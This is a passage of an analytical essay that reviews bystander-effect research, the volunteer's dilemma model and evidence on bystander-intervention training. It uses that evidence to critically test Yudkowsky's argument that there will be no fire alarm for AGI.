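*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research based on digital data, goes further and claims the footage "demonstrates conclusively" that encouraging people to intervene is not the key problem in serious emergencies. The robberies alone make that doubtful. The studies also overlap, since the 93 clips in the study of risk are a subset of the 219, and much the same group of researchers wrote most of the studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than if separate teams had studied different cities.

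The evidence is also correlational. Large crowds gather in particular places at particular hours, and perhaps around particular kinds of fight, so something other than crowd size could explain why help is more likely. To address this, Lindegaard's group plans to combine 4,000 clips from Cape Town and Amsterdam with virtual-reality experiments that can test causes, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

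The biggest limitation of the footage for Yudkowsky's argument is that fights are seldom ambiguous. Someone who sees a man kicking another man on the ground doesn't need to check other people's faces to know that something is wrong. The footage is good evidence against the popular belief, encouraged by the Genovese story, that crowds usually stand by and watch. But Yudkowsky's claim is about signs that people can argue over, and a crowd that breaks up a fight might still sit quietly in a room filling with smoke. If anything, the sharp rise in intervention once aggression becomes visible fits the view that people wait until danger is plain.

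### Whether intervening works

A bystander who intervenes may not help. Ejbye-Ernst's doctoral thesis, *Intervention in (inter)action* (2022), examined 52 conflicts on the streets of Amsterdam to see whether aggressive people were less likely to continue if a bystander had just intervened. Ejbye-Ernst divided each conflict into three-second periods and selected the 1,274 that came just after one of the 122 people fighting or quarrelling had behaved aggressively.

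Intervention by a bystander roughly halved the odds that an aggressor would continue. For an aggressor who would otherwise have continued 40% of the time, the chance would fall to about 25%. The analysis compared each aggressor's behavior at different moments in the same conflict, so differences in temperament between people can't explain the result. But bystanders may have tended to step in when an aggressor was already tiring.

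Holding people back, pushing them away or blocking their path more than halved the odds that they would carry on, whether or not they knew the person intervening. Calming gestures, gentle touches and signs of disapproval had no detectable effect, but there were only about 70 cases of these, so Ejbye-Ernst can't rule out that they help a good deal or even make things worse. The footage had no sound, so it didn't capture spoken appeals. The 90.9% figure counts interventions as slight as a raised palm, and there is no good evidence that this stops a fight.

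Having more bystanders may help in these conflicts too. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) describes a study by Levine, Taylor and Best of 42 public assaults, in which most bystander actions were meant to calm the conflict. One pattern that worked was several bystanders acting together. Two people can hold two aggressors at once, which a lone peacemaker can't do.

### The killing of George Floyd

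On 25 May 2020, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for nine and a half minutes while he lay handcuffed in the street. In *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, Mark Levine and three other psychologists combined 12 videos from phones, street cameras and officers' body cameras into a transcript of what the bystanders said and did. Most of this footage had sound, unlike the footage in the other studies.

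Eight bystanders, all strangers to Floyd and to one another, spoke up 205 times in just under 12 minutes, including 177 times to the police. They most often commented on Floyd's condition or the officers' conduct, saying that he couldn't breathe or wasn't resisting. They also asked questions, such as whether he had a pulse, and told the officers to get off him. When they got no useful answer, they repeated themselves and became more insistent.

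Nobody tried to pull Chauvin away. When one man stepped off the pavement, another officer ordered him back and Chauvin drew his pepper spray. Bystanders stepped into the road several more times, and the officer sent them back each time. Physical force was the only kind of intervention that had a detectable effect in Amsterdam, but here it would have meant fighting armed police officers, who could have arrested or hurt anyone who tried.

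The bystanders may have come close to succeeding. On five occasions one of the officers, Thomas Lane, raised a concern with his colleagues soon after a bystander raised a similar one. When Genevieve Hansen, an off-duty firefighter, told the officers to check for a pulse, Lane asked whether they had found one. Each time the others ignored him, rejected the suggestion or failed to back him up, and he didn't press the point. The psychologists take the timing as evidence that the bystanders influenced Lane, which is plausible, but he was taking part in the restraint and could have become worried on his own.

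The psychologists blame the officers for the failure, not the bystanders, which seems right. They also suggest that statements about Floyd's condition worked better on the police than questions or demands because they challenged the officers' authority less directly. This is much less certain, because it depends on five brief remarks by one officer, Lane. Statements of this kind were also what the bystanders said most often, so some would have come before Lane's remarks by chance.

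Whether an intervention succeeds also depends on what it was meant to achieve. Filming did not save Floyd's life, but the video that 17-year-old Darnella Frazier posted online set off protests around the world. The bystanders' actions also became an important part of Chauvin's trial.

In the smoke-filled room experiment, any student who reported the smoke found a member of staff who promised to deal with it, so the experiment can't illustrate this kind of failure. The people around Floyd recognised the emergency, took responsibility and spoke up in front of strangers, but the officers who could have ended it would not listen. People who warn about AGI may face the same difficulty if the decision to stop belongs to a company or a government. More of them would speak up if they overcame the fear of looking foolish, but the decision-makers could still ignore them.

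## The volunteer's dilemma as a model of inaction

A person can recognise an emergency, have no fear of looking foolish and want somebody to deal with it, yet do nothing because he hopes somebody else will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). He linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described, but the players need not misread the emergency or feel any less responsible. They only have to prefer that somebody else act.

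### How the game works

Suppose several tenants share a house and the boiler breaks. Somebody has to spend an hour on the phone to the landlord, and a working boiler is worth four hours of each tenant's time. The general version has N players, each of whom gains U if anyone acts. Each player who acts loses K, which is less than U, even if others also act. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

A tenant living alone would make the call, but one with housemates would prefer to call only if nobody else is going to. One stable arrangement is for a particular tenant always to call, but tenants who can't talk to each other can't choose which one. Game theorists therefore usually look for an equilibrium in which all the players follow the same strategy and none could do better by changing it alone. Here that strategy has to involve chance, because if everyone were certain to call, each tenant could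 save an hour by not calling, and if nobody were going to call, each would gain three hours by calling.

Let a be the probability that a tenant abstains. Someone who calls gets U − K for certain. Someone who abstains gets U unless all N − 1 of the others abstain too, which happens with probability a^(N−1). The tenants will leave the decision to chance only if the two options are equally good:

U − K = U × (1 − a^(N−1))

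This simplifies to a^(N−1) = K/U, so each player abstains with probability:

a = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

All N players abstain with probability a^N, which is:

(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

For the boiler, K/U is one hour divided by four, or 0.25.

| Tenants | Each one calls | Nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 25% |

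As expected, each tenant becomes less likely to call as the household grows. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the chance of anyone calling also falls. A tenant is willing to call only if there is a large enough chance that none of the others will, and that chance has to be 25% however many others there are. The chance that nobody calls is this 25% multiplied by the tenant's own chance of abstaining, which rises with the size of the household.

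The players also do poorly in this equilibrium. Each tenant ends up three hours ahead on average, which he could have guaranteed by always calling. If the tenants drew lots to choose who calls, the caller would still be three hours ahead and everyone else four. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) notes that some theorists doubt whether rational people would play such an unprofitable equilibrium. One of them, John Harsanyi, had a theory of rational play under which everyone volunteers.

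### The smoke-filled room as a volunteer's dilemma

The groups of three students in the smoke experiment resemble players in this game. They were strangers who barely spoke, and one report would have been enough for all of them. Five of the eight groups stayed silent. Setting (K/U)^(3/2) equal to five-eighths gives a K/U of about 0.73, so each student should report with a probability of about 15%. Three of the 24 students (12.5%) reported.

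The match is almost automatic because K/U is chosen to fit the number of silent groups. Any model in which three people decide separately would give each of them about a 15% chance of reporting if it were fitted to the same number.

The seizure experiment allows a fairer test, because the reporting rate at one group size can be used to predict the rate at another. Of the students who believed there was one other listener, 62% reported the fit before the sound cut out, which implies a K/U of about 0.38. In equilibrium, each of five listeners would then have a 21% chance of reporting, and there would be a 30% chance that nobody did. The observed individual rate was 31%, which implies about a 16% chance that nobody would report. That condition had only 13 students, too few to rule out the prediction, but the results show no sign that the victim was worse off with more listeners.

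A K/U of 0.73 is also hard to believe if the students thought they were in danger, because it would mean that walking into the corridor was nearly three-quarters as bad as leaving a fire unreported. The ratio makes more sense if they thought a fire was very unlikely. For example, if an unreported fire would be 1,000 times as bad as the walk, K/U is 0.73 when the chance of fire is about one in 730. But Latané and Darley's main explanation was that a student became less worried because the other two looked calm, and the game leaves this out because it treats the players' beliefs as fixed.

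Two other results from the smoke experiment don't fit the model. Since K is less than U, a person alone should always act, but six of the 24 lone students never reported the smoke. The model can account for this if we assume that a quarter of people wouldn't report smoke in any circumstances. The students who sat with two confederates are harder to explain. The confederates had noticed the smoke and ignored it, so these students were nearly in the position of someone alone, and under the same assumption about 75% of them should have reported it. Only one in ten did. The model can explain this only if the other nine still expected one of the confederates to get up, which is hard to believe after several minutes of stinging smoke.

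The game is more useful for testing Latané and Darley's remark that the presence of others could hardly dilute a man's responsibility for saving himself. Every player in the volunteer's dilemma benefits if someone volunteers, so none needs to care about the others to have a reason to act. With three players and a K/U of 0.25, a purely selfish player still leaves his own safety to the other two half the time.

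The volunteer's dilemma explains inaction only when one person's action protects everyone. Someone who leaves a building when the alarm sounds saves only himself, so nobody gains by letting a companion go first. Yet in Kinateder and Warren's fire-alarm experiment, a passive companion cut the share of people who left from 52% to 18%. Latané and Darley's remark was wrong as a general rule, but they were probably right that something other than diffusion of responsibility kept people in their seats.

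Higher stakes make players in the game more likely to act. If K/U is 0.001, each of three players acts 97% of the time, and even in a huge group the chance that nobody acts is only about one in 1,000. A group that knew one person's small sacrifice would prevent a catastrophe would almost never fail to act. The volunteer's dilemma therefore can't explain inaction on AGI among people who already believe the danger is extreme, unless acting requires a large sacrifice or one person's action isn't enough.

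### Whether larger groups fail more often

Economists and sociologists have tested the game with people playing for points or money. *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action* (Franzen, 1995) stands out for its range of group sizes. Holt's textbook on economic experiments, *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, reports Franzen's results for a game in which volunteering cost half of what each player stood to gain. The equilibrium columns below show the formulas' values for that ratio.

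| Group size | Each volunteered | Equilibrium | Nobody volunteered | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | 0% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 1% | 0% | 50% |

People did volunteer less as groups grew from two to seven, but after that the rate levelled off at between 20% and 35%. At that rate, a group of 101 would almost certainly include a volunteer, whereas at equilibrium there would be an even chance that nobody volunteered. The figures for how often nobody volunteered match what the individual rates would produce if people decided independently, so they are probably calculations rather than counts of real groups.

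Weesie and Franzen mailed questionnaires to students in Berne, telling them that their payment would depend on their own choice and on those of one, three or seven others. When volunteering cost 40 of the 100 points at stake, 46% volunteered in pairs and 24% in groups of four or eight. When it cost 80 points, 21% volunteered in pairs, 18% in groups of four and 15% in groups of eight. At these rates, the chance of at least one volunteer rises from 71% in pairs to 89% in groups of eight at the lower cost, and from 38% to 73% at the higher cost. In the game's equilibrium, this chance falls as the group grows at both costs. Weesie and Franzen conclude that a victim should hope for a large group of bystanders.

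Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, got the same two results in a laboratory. As groups grew, individuals volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but the share of groups with no volunteer also fell, which the theory does not predict. They explain this by adding "noise" to the model, meaning that players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, particularly when the two have similar expected payoffs. *Application*, a statistics tutorial that reanalyses their data, gives the payoffs, which make K/U 0.25, as in the boiler example. It also gives the volunteering rates that best fit the data once the model includes noise. The last column below is calculated from those rates.

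| Group size | Each volunteers, equilibrium | Each volunteers, with noise | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Random error in people's choices pushes each person's chance of volunteering towards 50%. In pairs, this makes people volunteer slightly less than the model predicts. In a group of twelve, it raises each person's chance from 12% to 20%, which makes it more likely that at least one person volunteers. This explanation is plausible, but the extra volunteers may not be making mistakes. Goeree and colleagues found that players varied considerably in how often they volunteered, and some people may enjoy being the one who helps.

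It is now well established that the prediction about groups fails. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the predicted fall in individual volunteering but typically not the fall in group success. It analyses a version of the game in which effort may fail, and in that version a larger group can do either better or worse.

These results make the smoke experiment look unusual. Players who can't see one another's faces hold back individually, but a larger group still usually produces a volunteer. Groups in the smoke-filled room apparently did worse than a student alone, so the wish to let somebody else volunteer probably isn't the whole explanation.

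### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Real bystanders can wait and see, so they seldom make a single decision to act or not. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that when players can observe one another, they choose how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will act.

A simple version shows what this does to the delay. Suppose that each second without action costs every player D, and that each player has a chance h of acting in the next second. Someone who waits one more second loses D, but saves K if one of the N − 1 others acts in that time. Waiting and acting are equally good when:

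(N − 1) × h × K = D

The first person then acts after an average of (N − 1)/N × K/D seconds. If acting is as unpleasant as 60 seconds of delay, a person alone acts at once, a pair takes 30 seconds on average, three people take 40, and a very large group takes almost 60.

In the smoke experiment, three of the eight groups reported the smoke within six minutes. At that rate, the average wait for a report would be about 13 minutes and K/D would be about 19 minutes, which means each student would have to dislike going to the corridor as much as sitting in the smoke for 19 minutes. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but even the top of the confidence interval for the share of groups that reported gives a K/D of more than six minutes. A student who took the smoke for steam or dreaded making a fuss might feel that way, but one who thought the building might be on fire would not.

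The best test of waiting is in Campos-Mercade's *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (2020). At a laboratory in Copenhagen, 80 people played either a victim or a bystander. A victim started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up four points to stop the loss. In the main rounds, each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had. The bystanders sat at separate computers and knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so they couldn't misread the emergency or worry about raising a false alarm.

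| Bystanders | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| Two | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| Four | 11% | 35% | 98% |

The share of people who helped at once fell sharply when others could help, but the share who never helped rose much less. Most of those who would have helped immediately if alone were still willing to help, but waited to see if they had to. Campos-Mercade argues that this favours the volunteer's dilemma over diffusion of responsibility, which he defines as feeling less bad about not helping. If people in groups had only felt less responsible, more of them should have never helped. His argument is reasonable under that definition, but Darley and Latané also used the term for a bystander's hope that someone else was already dealing with the problem.

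Some people offered to help only after 16 to 19 seconds, when helping would cost them four points and save the victim one to four points. Campos-Mercade suggests that they hoped another bystander would step in first, as one did in most cases, but didn't want to think of themselves as someone who would never help.

Victims did better with more bystanders, again contrary to the equilibrium. They were less likely to get help immediately (34% with two or four bystanders, compared with 61% with one) but more likely to get it eventually. When the bystanders played in real time instead of choosing in advance, the share of victims who got help again rose with group size, from 79% to 88% to 92%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from a different game, in which people gave less often when others could also give, but the recipient was better off.

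Campos-Mercade's explanation is that people differ. About 30% of the bystanders never helped, and a victim with only one bystander had nobody else to turn to if that person was selfish. To see when a crowd is worse than one person, suppose that a share s of people would do nothing even alone, and that the rest know roughly how large this share is but not who is in it. A lone person then fails to act with probability s. In a very large group, the chance that nobody acts still approaches K/U, because the willing people adjust to make up for the unwilling ones. A large crowd is therefore more likely to fail than one person only if K/U is greater than s. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), the answer likewise depends on how many people would do the right thing.

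Under this rule, crowds are a danger mainly when the burden of acting is large relative to the benefit and almost everyone would act if alone. A crowd helps when many people would do nothing if alone, because it is more likely to include someone who cares.

### Unequal and shared costs

So far K has been the same for every player, but one person is often better placed to act than the rest. Suppose that two students notice smoke. The one by the door would find it easy to report (K/U = 0.1), while the one in the far corner would have to climb over furniture (K/U = 0.5). If both leave the decision to chance, the student in the corner is, absurdly, more likely to report in equilibrium. Each student's chance of abstaining has to make the other indifferent between reporting and abstaining, so the student by the door reports only 50% of the time and the one in the corner 90%.

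It is much more natural for the student by the door to go, and for both students to expect this. When acting is easier for one person than for the others, everybody can tell whose job it is, which identical strangers cannot do. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) found that unequal groups could coordinate in this way when somebody had to pay to punish a person who broke a social norm. But *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues) found that players in the laboratory did not reliably settle on the arrangement in which the person with the lowest cost acts. In real emergencies, people may also disagree about who that person is, or not know.

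Costs can also fall when several people act together. Weesie and Franzen give the example of a restaurant where somebody is smoking against the rules. The other customers may be too embarrassed to complain, but each feels less embarrassed if several do. In half of the researchers' questionnaires, the volunteers split the cost equally instead of each bearing all of it, which roughly doubled the odds that a person would volunteer. The clearest gain was in pairs facing the higher cost, where the volunteering rate rose from 21% to 53%, but there was no gain in groups of eight facing the lower cost.

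Yudkowsky's fire alarm works in much the same way, because people who all get up at once share the embarrassment. But sharing it doesn't remove the temptation to stay seated when one person's report would be enough. In the equilibrium of the game where volunteers share the burden, each player is still less likely to act in a larger group, because players who leave the task to others bear none of the burden.

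## Training people to intervene

If people hold back because they take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or because they hope somebody else will act, learning about these tendencies might make them more likely to intervene. In 1978, Beaman and colleagues tested this by teaching students about the bystander effect and later leading each of them into a room where a man lay on the floor.

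### A lesson on the bystander effect

InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a web page for psychology students, describes the procedure. The researchers divided 80 psychology students into four groups of 20. One group watched a 50-minute film that explained Latané and Darley's model of helping and re-enacted their experiments. A second heard a lecture with the same content but no re-enactments. A third heard a lecture on emotion and obesity, and the fourth had no lesson.

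Two weeks later, every student came to a seemingly unrelated study of communication. Each student arrived with a confederate, and the two found the man on the floor. The confederate neither helped nor commented. Students counted as helping if they went to the man, called out to him, told the confederate that they should get help, or reported him to the experimenter.

The film and the lecture worked about equally well. Of the 40 students who had learned about the bystander effect, 17 (42.5%) helped, compared with 10 of the 40 others (25%). By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. The results are compatible with effects ranging from a slight decrease in the rate of helping to an increase of nearly 40 percentage points.

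The design is also a problem because students could have guessed that the emergency was staged. They had just learned that psychologists stage emergencies in front of unhelpful strangers, and then faced that same situation. The researchers excluded three students who connected the two studies, but others may have been suspicious without admitting it. A student who guessed that the man was acting might have helped in order to pass the test, or might have left him there because he wasn't ill.

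Everyone in the experiment had a passive companion, so it can't show whether the lesson weakened the bystander effect or simply made students more helpful in general. More than half of the students who had taken the lesson still did nothing for the man on the floor, which suggests that knowing about the bystander effect is far from enough to overcome it.

### How campus programmes work

Most later programmes teach people to respond to a particular danger, often sexual assault. Since 2013, US law has required colleges in federal student-aid programmes to offer new students sexual violence training that covers bystander intervention. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019) explains that bystander programmes aim to get students through Latané and Darley's steps.

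Trainers describe the warning signs of a risky situation, such as somebody leading a drunk person away from a party, to help students notice and interpret it. They encourage students to take responsibility by building sympathy for victims and by treating students as allies instead of potential attackers, which makes young men less defensive. Bringing in the Bystander, one of the best-known programmes, teaches that the whole community has a duty to prevent assault, whether the victim is a man or a woman.

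Students also learn what to say and do. In Green Dot, another programme, a "red dot" is behaviour that may contribute to violence and a "green dot" is an action that makes it less likely. Students learn three ways of responding: confronting the people involved, distracting them or delegating the job to somebody else. The last two probably make acting less embarrassing. A student who interrupts a couple to ask about a lost phone hasn't accused anyone, so loses little if nothing was wrong.

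Kettrey and colleagues pooled research on these programmes in a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which assesses evidence on social policy. They found 27 studies, 21 of them randomised and 25 from the United States. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' g, where a positive value means the training helped.

| What the studies measured | Within two weeks | After one to four months |
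|---|---|---|
| Noticing warning signs | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Recognising that a situation calls for action | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Taking responsibility | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Knowing what to do | 0.54 (not significant) | 0.63 (one study) |
| Confidence in one's ability to help | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Intention to help | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Helping, as students reported it | Not measured | 0.27 |

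The effect on reported helping is small but useful. If half of untrained students would step in given the chance, an effect of 0.27 means that about 62% of trained students would. Another meta-analysis, by Jouriles and colleagues, covered 24 studies of undergraduates and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.39, which shrank over time but was still significant after three months (summarised in PreventConnect, 2020).

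The effect after that is less clear. Six months to a year after training, Kettrey and colleagues found an average effect on reported helping of 0.12, which was not significant. They conclude that the benefit fades and suggest refresher sessions. That is probably right, but only four studies followed students for that long, and the confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.32, so the effect may have disappeared or may not have faded at all.

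### Whether students really help more

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by students. Questionnaires usually ask whether they have done things such as walking a drunk friend home. Trained students have learned which answers the trainers hope for, and may now count ordinary kindness as intervention. Kettrey and colleagues rated 20 of the 21 randomised studies as having a high risk of bias because the studies relied on self-reports. They also rated 17 of the 21 as high-risk for other reasons, usually because the researchers had developed the programme or worked closely with those who had.

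How often students help also depends on how often they see trouble. If a programme made parties safer, its students could report fewer interventions even if they were more willing to step in.

It is also uncertain whether the programmes work by getting people through the steps. *Effects of bystander sexual assault prevention programs on promoting intervention skills* (Kettrey and Marx, 2020) pooled 19 studies with 7,920 participants. Trained students reported intervening more and were better at identifying situations that called for action, but training had no significant effect on noticing events, taking responsibility or knowing how to help.

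A trial of Bringing in the Bystander compared one 90-minute session with three. Kettrey and colleagues report that the effect on recognising risky situations about two months later was 0.46 after one session and 1.07 after three. But when they used the three-session results instead of the one-session results, the average effect on reported helping across the randomised studies fell slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20. The extra training apparently made students much surer about what they were seeing, but no more likely to act.

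Promoters can make such programmes sound more effective than they are. Klein, in *Meta-Analysis Highlights Effectiveness of Bringing in the Bystander® College*, says that 14 evaluations show the programme works. Klein lists improvements in students' attitudes, confidence and intentions, but none in their behaviour, which the meta-analysis also covered.

Evidence from workplaces is thinner. *Bystander interventions against gender-based violence and harassment in the workplace*, a review of training for employees, found only two studies that counted how often people intervened. In one, trained participants intervened more than others. In the other, they became more inclined to intervene but did not do so more often. Training can also backfire. In another study, men who took the training became less likely to see coercive sexual harassment as a problem and less willing to report it.

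### Whether there is less violence

A programme could get more people to intervene without protecting anyone, so the best test is whether fewer people come to harm. Kettrey and colleagues found only six studies that asked students whether they had committed sexual assault, and the programmes had no significant effect on their answers. After six months to a year, the average effect was 0.10, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.30. *Effects of Campus Sexual Assault Prevention Programs on Attitudes and Behaviors* (Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 80 studies of campus prevention programmes of all kinds. It found a small reduction in the number of students who became victims (g = 0.15), but no significant effect on committing assault.

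The strongest trial of a bystander programme had a more encouraging result. In *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence*, Coker, Bush and colleagues (2017) tested Green Dot in 26 Kentucky high schools. In each of 13 regions, they randomly assigned one school to the programme and another to a waiting list. Educators from rape crisis centres gave a 50-minute speech to students in the programme schools each year. From the second year, the educators also offered five hours of training to students whom their peers respected or imitated, hoping their new habits would spread to the rest.

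Every spring from 2010 to 2014, the researchers gave students an anonymous questionnaire about violence in the past 12 months. These are the shares who said they had committed or experienced sexual violence, which included coercing someone into sex:

| Year of programme | Committed it, Green Dot schools | Committed it, other schools | Experienced it, Green Dot schools | Experienced it, other schools |
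|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 7.0% | 7.3% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 13.2% | 14.9% |

By the last two years, students in the Green Dot schools were about a fifth less likely to report committing sexual violence and about an eighth less likely to report experiencing it. Coker and colleagues also estimated that the average Green Dot school had 120 fewer acts of sexual violence in the third year, a drop of 43%. The share of students who admitted any violence fell much less, so those who did admit it must have reported fewer acts each. The total depends heavily on the few students who ticked "ten or more times". Some of them may have been joking, although the researchers removed questionnaires with contradictory answers.

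Students in the Green Dot schools knew about the programme and may have become more reluctant to admit committing violence. They had less reason to hide being victims, so the drop in reported victimisation makes a real reduction more plausible. Kettrey and colleagues left an earlier report on this trial out of their averages because the trial's researchers had surveyed whole schools each year instead of following individual students. Their finding of no significant effect on assault therefore leaves out the best evidence for an effect.

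Even if violence did fall, bystanders may not have caused the drop. A student who hears a speech about coercion may decide not to coerce anyone, so no one needs to intervene.

In *The Effectiveness of Interventions on Bullying and Cyberbullying Bystander*, Chen, Lin and colleagues pooled 49 studies on school bullying and found that programmes improved bystanders' behaviour by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. They list samples of under 100 people among the features of effective programmes. But publication bias may have inflated the results of these small studies, so the true average may be lower.

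*Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying* (Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of children and teenagers. The programmes led to a 37% lower risk of being bullied and a 25% lower risk of bullying others, but had no significant effect on defending victims. These results came from different sets of studies, and 14 of the 23 studies reported no follow-up after the programme ended.

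KiVa, a Finnish programme that puts particular emphasis on bystanders, has a similar record. *Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions* (Cohane and Schneider, 2024) describes its first large trial, in 78 schools. Pupils in KiVa schools defended victims more often at first, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey. By then, fewer pupils were helping or encouraging the bullies. In a later trial with other age groups, defending decreased. Bullying still fell in KiVa schools. Bullies may stop without being confronted when they lose other pupils' support, and another study traced part of the drop to pupils' belief that their teachers disapproved of bullying.

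### Rare and unfamiliar dangers

Campus and school programmes teach people to recognise a known event and respond to it in a known way. Trainers know of many previous assaults, so they can describe how one tends to begin, and they can tell students whom to fetch. They have no past cases of a catastrophe caused by AGI, and experts may disagree about whether a particular sign is a warning.

Students can also use their training soon, perhaps at a party the same week. A benefit that fades within a year would be of little use against a danger that might be ten years away, unless people took refresher courses for a decade without ever needing them. It would also be very hard to tell whether training for such a danger worked. Coker and colleagues needed tens of thousands of questionnaires to detect a change in something that happened to about one student in seven each year.

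False alarms matter more when the danger is unfamiliar. The usual questions about recognising a risky situation measure whether students feel uncertain, but they don't test whether students can tell a real threat from a harmless scene. Being too ready to act does little damage if a student only interrupts a happy couple, but halting a valuable technology because of a misread sign would do much more.

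Beaman's lesson is easier to transfer because it was about how people influence one another, not about a particular danger. Other people's calm is poor evidence of safety, whether they are ignoring smoke or a worrying test result. But the evidence that knowing this changes behaviour comes from 80 students, who came across a man lying on the floor two weeks after the lesson.

People can also learn what their peers really think. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention* reports that people are consistently more likely to intervene in sexual violence when they believe their peers support it. An organisation could survey its members anonymously and publish the results, without needing an agreed list of warning signs. If most members were privately worried, each could speak with less fear of looking foolish, but if most were calm, the results might make the worried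 ones even quieter.

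## How writers on AI risk use the experiment, and where the comparison fails

Yudkowsky wrote about the smoke-filled room in his 2009 blog post *Bystander Apathy*, eight years before he applied the experiment to AGI. The post doesn't discuss AI. It describes the bystander effect as one of the few biases that shrink a lot once people hear about them, a stronger claim than Beaman's experiment with 80 students can support. Yudkowsky names diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance as the two main causes. He adds that nervousness about acting in public "may also play a role", perhaps because the first person to act seems to be claiming high status.

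*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) instead makes nervousness the main cause and leaves out diffusion of responsibility. Yudkowsky names no newer experiment to justify the change. He says he has read several replications and variations, calls the size of the effect "blatant", and doesn't expect the replication crisis to overturn it. He was probably right that the effect is real, but its average size in the 2011 review was about a fifth of its size in the smoke experiment.

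More recent writing often keeps Yudkowsky's conclusion without mentioning the experiment. When Reed Albergotti (2025) interviewed him for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Yudkowsky still blamed embarrassment, saying "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist." Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, a July 2026 newsletter on AI bills in Congress and other news, is subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm". An October essay in Time by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) is headlined *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

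### The steps of the 2017 argument

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who see a possible danger in company hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. They mistake this fear for doubt about whether the danger is real.
3. Every sign of AGI, short of AGI itself, will be arguable, so no sign will make it common knowledge that acting is acceptable.
4. People who wait until they feel sure will therefore wait until it is too late to help much.

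He supports the second premise by comparing smoke with fire alarms. If doubt kept people in their seats when they saw smoke, they should hesitate even more when they hear an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people have "no trouble reacting" to alarms, he argues, so something other than doubt must hold them back when they see smoke.

People often stay when an alarm sounds, though. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, only about half of the people who were alone left, and 18% of those with a passive companion did. Those who do leave may have reasons unrelated to embarrassment. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people have practised leaving at the sound of an alarm since childhood, whereas nobody practises leaving at the sight of smoke.

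Yudkowsky also offers a test for readers who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that everyone else on Earth gave the same estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel very different, he argues, their hesitation wasn't really about when AGI will arrive.

This is a fair test of whether doubt about timing is the obstacle, but it doesn't show that the obstacle is embarrassment, because universal agreement would also make many policies far more likely to work. If only one company pauses its research, it may achieve little except falling behind, while a pause by every company could reduce the danger. A company's managers could feel very differently about the two cases without being embarrassed in either.

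The third premise has better support. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than many had thought. Sceptics can say the same about any later milestone. In the forum discussion *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar argument, prompted by the odd behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argues that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened, so people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug.

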